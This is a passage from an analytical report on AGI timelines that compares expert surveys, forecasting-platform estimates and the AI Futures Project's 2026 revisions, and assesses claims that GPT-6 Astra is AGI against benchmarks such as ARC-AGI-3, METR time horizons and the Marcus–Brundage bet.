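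Experts were already giving dates in the 2040s more than a decade ago. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a paper first published years earlier, reports survey answers collected in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, a range that includes AI Impacts' newest date of 2042. But Müller and Bostrom surveyed different people and defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The similar dates therefore don't show that expert opinion has returned to where it was.

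### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes them as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also questions superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms an expert at the 90th percentile on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, FRI reported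 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

Readers could easily take 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Their answers imply a later year, because the 2050 figure ignores the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 and an 80% chance that it arrives by 2100. The date at which the chance reaches 50% depends on how the additional 40% is spread over those 50 years. If it is spread evenly, the date is about 2062. If AGI instead has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the date is about 2058. An annual chance of roughly 2.2% fits both of the panel's figures well.

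These dates are approximate, because 80% and 2050 are medians of separate answers, and no single expert may have given both. But for any forecaster who thinks AGI might not arrive before 2100, the year by which AGI is more likely than not must be later than their answer to the conditional question. For example, someone who gave AGI less than a 50% chance this century could still answer "2050" to the conditional question, but wouldn't consider AGI more likely than not by any year this century.

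FRI's definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, allows the system to fall short on a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents, by which time systems had improved. Both differences should have made the panel's date earlier than 2042, but it is later, even before the correction for the missing 20%. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations asked different people. FRI's panel includes economists, who may expect less of AI than those who build it. The requirement that most of the panel agree could also make the date somewhat later.

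### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which it combines into a running estimate. Sarma and colleagues report that its forecasters once thought AGI was about 50 years away, but by 2025 thought it was about five. This was true even for the question whose criteria for AGI include robotics.

The forecast date on that question has since moved later. In Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system in October 2032. The review's "five years" is rounded, so the exact change is uncertain, but the date seems to have slipped by about two years. Forecasters therefore expected a longer wait in July 2026 than they had a year or so earlier.

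To satisfy the question, a system must, among other things, assemble a model car from written instructions when connected to a suitable robot. A forecaster who expects AI to improve quickly at mathematics but slowly at handling small parts would therefore give a late date. About 1,800 people forecast an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", which doesn't require robotics, and they put it in August 2028. Its criteria include playing an old video game and passing a form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Someone has to run these tests to settle the question, so a capable system could exist for some time before that happens.

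Forecasters gave both dates before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September and the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so they may have changed their minds since.

### The AI Futures Project and the year 2034

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then AI research in 2027. The press now often cites Kokotajlo as an expert who has moved his date for AGI much later. Voss (2026) wrote in October, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had revised his median date from 2027 to 2034 in January of that year.

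*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, reports that the December 2025 model from Kokotajlo's group forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. These were probably not Kokotajlo's own dates, because the public version of the model originally used his colleague Eli Lifland's settings by default. The group later switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce confusion. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030".

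2027 was the single year he had considered most likely, not his median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Independent compared an old most-likely year with a new median, which made the shift look larger. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. A journalist who quoted 2027 one month and 2029 the next would report a two-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

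AI Futures Project moved its forecast later during 2025, though by less than the headline suggests. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many other people had also pushed their dates back over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

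#### Three moves in 2026

The group had twice moved its forecasts earlier before Voss's article appeared. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

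Part of the reason was new data on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo had thought that horizons were doubling every five and a half months and now thought they were doubling every four. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A good part of the change came from this judgement of one model rather than from the measured trend. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement brings the forecast forward by log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months.

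In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly and added two new methods. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend the trend to forecast when uplift will reach the level of an automated coder. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the next three doublings would take them to 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. They wanted an alternative to time horizons because nobody knows which horizon, if any, would amount to full automation.

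The biggest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said that a superhuman AI researcher was now likely to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

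Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

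They then estimated a date for the superhuman researcher in several ways, and most of the results fell between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures and would share any error there. METR said that it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

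In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were belatedly correcting forecasts they should have changed months before. If so, part of November's shift reflects evidence from earlier in the year that forecasters had been slow to accept.

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be an AGI, because it could be brilliant at designing training methods and still fail the ordinary tasks in Legg's test. Automation of all white-collar work comes much closer, and would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if it also counted as "most economically valuable work". The group does say what it is forecasting. By contrast, Lee notes that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and no definition,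 so the prediction can't be scored when the year is over.

### Surveys on whether present methods are enough

The forecasts so far are about timing. A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) comes closest to testing whether developers know how to build AGI. Voss reports that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

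The result is strong evidence against the idea that scaling up current approaches would be enough to reach AGI. But a respondent could have rejected that idea and still believed that developers knew what to add. It isn't clear whether Amodei's longer context or Brockman's new training environments count as scaling up. A researcher who took "scaling" to mean larger pretraining runs might have answered "very unlikely" while agreeing with Amodei about everything else.

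"Current" also refers to different systems now. When AAAI published the survey, OpenAI's first reasoning model was six months old, and some of the systems respondents were judging have since been replaced by ones trained quite differently. The question didn't specify a date, so the answers don't show when respondents expected AGI.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of those polled, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough.

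These figures don't show that doubt about present methods has fallen from 76% to 52%. Someone who told Cybernews that current methods "might" be enough could have told AAAI that success was unlikely. If that group is counted with those who said a breakthrough was needed, the Cybernews figure is 78.6% and the fall disappears. The Cybernews sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

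The poll is more useful for showing that many researchers treat when AGI will arrive and how to build it as separate questions. In it, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, a total of 68 people out of 103. Since 54 people thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 19 of those 68 must have thought so too, assuming that everyone answered both questions. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

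### Disagreement between groups

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power all show it. (Language models drafted most of their review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) The argument would be stronger if these methods were independent, but Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys, survey respondents follow the news, and they all see the same new AI models. The argument also applies best to the years before 2025, because the Metaculus date for general AI has since moved later.

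According to the review, differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Where people work also seems to matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

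Company researchers may expect AGI sooner than academics do because they can use systems that the public hasn't seen and so know more. But they also chose to work at these companies, often own shares in them, and spend their days among people who expect AGI soon, which may bias their forecasts. Interviews can't separate these two explanations, so they don't settle whom to believe. Academics may be biased too, since many have built careers on ideas that would matter less if scaling worked.

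Surveys differ on whether the public expects more from AI than experts do. In FRI's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, Portfolio reports. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. But a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues found that the public and AI experts had fairly similar expectations, and that both were a little more inclined than superforecasters to expect rapid progress by 2030. That survey covered 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to klementoninvesting's *How fast is AI going to develop?*

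Karger's team asked people to weigh three described scenarios, whereas FRI asks its panel for particular numbers. A member of the public may find a story of rapid progress believable without expecting a high value for any one statistic. Superforecasters have an excellent general record, but Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results and found that they underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

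### For whom opinion has shifted

People who publish AI research have shifted towards earlier dates for AGI, but the evidence for this stops in December 2024. Members of the AI Futures Project have also shifted earlier overall, although they moved to later dates in 2025 before moving to much earlier ones in 2026, as Hassabis did. These recent shifts are large and come from people who follow the subject closely, but these people are few and are reacting to much the same evidence.

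The statement is false for Metaculus forecasters on general AI between 2025 and July 2026. Nobody has asked comparable groups of researchers the same question twice about whether present methods are enough, so any claim about whether the field has come to share the companies' view of the method is a guess.

| Group | Forecast or question | Direction and size of movement | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|
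| Authors of AI papers (AI Impacts) | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Earlier by 19 years, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 | December 2024 |
| Authors of AI papers (AI Impacts) | Every occupation automatable | Earlier by 66 years, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 | December 2024 |
| FRI's expert panel | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile expert on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | No trend; 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, or roughly 2058–2062 without that condition | April–May 2026 |
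| Metaculus forecasters | First general AI system, including robotics | Much earlier up to 2025, then later by about two years, to October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Later by three to five years in the group's 2025 model; Kokotajlo's median then earlier by more than a year, to mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Earlier; Lifland's median fell by about three years, to 2027 | November 2026 |
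| AAAI survey respondents | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | No trend; 76% unlikely or very unlikely | March 2025 |
| Cybernews poll respondents | Does AGI need a fundamental breakthrough? | No trend; 52.4% yes | October 2026 |

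## What tests of present systems show about general ability

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of AI researchers said that AGI already existed. Two executives had said the same a month earlier, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Test results can't settle whether AGI exists until people agree on what counts as AGI, but they show in fair detail what Astra and its rivals can do.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

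At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Five months earlier he had estimated that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and expected the rest to take a couple of years. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition of AGI.

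A formal declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI would once have had legal consequences, because the company's contract with Microsoft contained terms that depended on AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was making such a declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

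Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the announcement. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction about what people will accept as AGI, so testing Astra alone could not refute it.

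The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that whether a system stores memories in its weights or in notes to itself is a detail, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Most definitions of AGI would allow a system to use notes, but someone still has to show that such a system learns as well as a person does.

Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite. "AGI has arrived", he wrote on X on 6 September, crediting Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. He had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an easier standard, an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever (Fortune, 2026).

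Huang did not repeat that standard in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said the idea of Astra building such a company would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, which is a good reason to want independent evidence but doesn't show that his claim is false.

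Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Searching for such things is close to the second phase of Shane Legg's proposed test. One confirmed example would show that Astra is not minimal AGI, but it would not rule out AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

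### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or test of AGI. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed. It wrote in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that no generally accepted test exists.

The proposals differ greatly in what they require. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the machine's design. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test measures how many human jobs a machine can do. Astra could in principle pass Turing's test without being able to do human jobs.

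The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. It noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it. Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

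#### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The most specific test in the comparison is a list of ten tasks that Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the bet they made on it in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

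They describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults might do, two as requiring expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. Taken in the order of their list, the tasks divide like this:

| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
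| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide the bet. The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to each one, using roughly $1 million in computation and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because Brundage had followed robotics less closely and they didn't want the bet to depend on hardware.

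The pass mark is harder to reach than it looks. A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would score six, two short of a pass. The other two points would have to come from the four hardest tasks, which most people could never do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these four tasks describe superintelligence, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus and Brundage never assumed that a well-educated adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, although Roytburg's article gives the impression that one can.

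In another respect the bet is more lenient than Legg's test, because a system could pass without understanding either films or novels. A score of eight would therefore be impressive but would not establish that a system is a minimal AGI, and a score of six would not rule it out.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later he credited Astra with one or two, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). The most likely are the video game and the mathematical proofs, because Astra did well at unfamiliar games and AI systems produced a lot of checkable mathematics in 2026. But the agreed standard for proofs is 20 successes on 20 papers from different fields, and commercial video games are far more varied than the ones Astra played.

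### A score based on psychologists' tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues combine their ten areas of ability into a percentage score. The areas are:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory, which holds information during a task
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

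Each of the ten areas counts for a tenth of the total, and a system scores 100% if it matches a well-educated adult in all of them. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on the same scale.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, released 29 months earlier in March 2023. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, until early 2029. This projection assumes that the last points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones, which the long-term memory result makes doubtful.

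Weighting the areas equally is also a problem, because a system that was perfect in nine areas but could store no long-term memories would score 90%, even though it couldn't learn a job as a person does. Another system might score 90% by falling a little short in every area, and it would probably be much more useful to work with. The ten separate scores are therefore more informative than the total, and a system qualifies as AGI under this definition only if all of them are high.

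Equal weighting limits how much any one area can inflate the total score. Knowledge, for example, can contribute at most ten points, however much a developer improves it. Most popular benchmarks test only knowledge, mathematics or programming, so a model can set records on many of them without scoring much higher on this scale.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games came from the same model in two different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move and keeps only the model's own notes, if it wrote any. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, keeps the reasoning as well.

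Suppose Astra pulls a lever, sees a door open, and guesses that the door will close after three turns. If its notes record only that the lever opens the door, it has to form that guess again, perhaps after the door has shut. With the other harness, the guess is still available on the next move.

The scores at different reasoning settings support this explanation. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, and Astra did better with reasoning off than at the low setting. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. Astra could evidently work out the games, and most of its failures under the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had already learned. The Provider Adapter runs were more than three times as fast overall.

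Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers make a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. ARC Prize's account supports this less than the two scores might suggest, because keeping a record of earlier reasoning is different from supplying hints about the games. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that people also remember their own reasoning between moves.

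The lower score still matters because deciding what to write down is a useful skill, one people rely on in any job too long to hold in their heads. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It also uses that harness to compare companies, since every model gets the same interface. But the 99.9% score is more relevant for judging the system OpenAI built.

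### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how much work an AI system can do, rather than how hard a question it can answer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so a system with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in one hour.

METR first has skilled people attempt each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people take two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours. In the original study, people had at most eight hours and could also fail by giving up or submitting a wrong answer. Leaving out those who ran out of time probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are.

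The models then attempt the same tasks. There are more than a hundred, all in software, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, P is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵇ must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 0.86, that is a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about three hours, but would also finish about 12% of tasks that take a person a month.

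The values have risen quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May 2026.

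#### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and the best models had begun to solve the hardest tasks in the set. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

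When few tasks are near the limit of a model's ability, one more success can change its estimated horizon substantially. Suppose five such tasks alone determine where the curve goes. If the model solves three of them instead of two, its success rate on them rises from 40% to 60%, and with b at 0.86, its estimated horizon grows by a factor of about 2.6. METR's real fit uses many more tasks, which makes it more stable, but easy tasks give little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

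On 20 November 2026, METR published a new measurement that uses harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new result weakens the objection that the growth in earlier figures came only from running out of hard tasks, because adding harder ones should have exposed that.

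#### When the horizon might reach a month

The horizon must double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)) to grow from 16 hours to a full-time month of work, or about 167 hours. Estimates based on METR's data put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 in METR's January 2026 analysis, about four months in some later estimates, and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

The table starts from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, which METR measured in March 2026, and then repeats the calculation from Astra's working week, taken as 40 hours in September. The last row, for the 80% horizon, assumes that this was a fifth of Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, as in the example above, so its starting point is illustrative rather than measured.

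| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon: 16 hours, March 2026 | 3.4 | 10 months (January 2027) | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 50% horizon: 40 hours, September 2026 | 2.1 | 6 months (March 2027) | 8 months (May 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| 80% horizon: 3.2 hours (assumed), March 2026 | 5.7 | 17 months (August 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) | 40 months (July 2029) |

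Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 7 to 16 months. If the 80% horizon were a tenth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, every date in the last row would be one doubling time later.

The starting value matters as much as the rate. With a doubling time of four months, the wait from Claude Opus 4.6's release is about 20 months at the lower end of that model's interval and about five months at the upper end. The calculation also assumes that the trend won't slow as tasks get longer, but month-long training exercises may be much harder to build than hour-long ones.

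A more basic assumption is that a month-long task in METR's set resembles a month of somebody's job. An employee's month usually contains many small tasks, most of which depend on other people or on earlier events. A system with a 167-hour horizon could do large, well-specified software projects about half the time. That would be worth a great deal of money, but the system might still fall short of Legg's minimal AGI, Hassabis's definition or HLMI.

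### What high scores establish

An essay in *Nature* also argues that AGI is already here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. They are right that a system can have one without the other, but the size of the gap depends on how the tasks were chosen.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Even a system with a perfect score may fail often enough to matter in a hospital or a bank. A system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tasks in a random sample, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Benchmark tasks are also rarely a random sample of real work.

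Most designers choose tasks that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, the policy writer Nathan Witkin notes other ways in which METR's earlier tasks were easier than real ones. None required a system to deal with other autonomous agents, few required it to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalised mistakes. He also argues that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a circle. That could distort the absolute horizons considerably, but it is a weaker objection to the doubling time, which would stay the same if every human time were multiplied by the same number.

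The choice of tasks can also make models look worse than they are. ARC Prize builds its tests from tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard, because it wants to measure the remaining gap. A low score on a new ARC test is therefore a poor guide to a model's average ability, just as a high score on a programming test is.

#### Progress after a test becomes a target

Scores often rise fastest after developers start working on a particular test. Chollet warned about this with ARC-AGI-3, and about seven months later Astra nearly completed the test. The games that count towards the score are not public, so developers could not simply memorise the answers, but they could practise on ARC Prize's public games or build similar ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from such practice and how much from greater general ability.

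A new test is more informative when developers have had no time to prepare for it. METR's November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he was not surprised.

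These results fit Marcus's prediction, made the day Astra came out, that it would do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They don't show that the models lack the judgement of ordinary people, since most adults couldn't design a useful evaluation of an AI system either. The comparison with people on philosophical arguments is better evidence about this, though it covers only one kind of task.

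#### Test scores and paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work, so tests that imitate office work measure it more directly than puzzles do. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers work with many steps.

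These are large improvements, but the scores are far below Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. They also don't show whether Astra outperforms people, as the charter requires. That would take human scores on the same tasks under the same conditions, since a professional might not score 100% either.

A score can also leave out how much supervision a system needed. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". That might count as a success on a benchmark, although the charter specifies "highly autonomous" systems. This is one person's experience with an older model, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

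METR has tried to measure value for money with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

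Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computation and running costs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stressed that its estimate of human costs was very uncertain, and Astra was not among the models tested. Even so, the trial shows that a system can be good value on a small project but poor value on a large one, which a pass rate would not show.

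The strongest recent challenge to METR's chart is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the tasks models can complete in this work are much shorter than those they can complete on METR's tests. The length of tasks that models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend had predicted.

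Company records also have a selection problem. As models improve, employees may give them harder and vaguer jobs of the same nominal length, so the success rate could stay flat even though the models are better. Naam also had little detailed data from Anthropic, whose rapid progress had persuaded the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. But his figures come from the kind of work that a claim about AGI is supposed to cover. If the horizon on such work is shorter and growing more slowly, the dates in the table are too early for a system that can do a month of an actual job.

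## Which missing abilities have a known remedy

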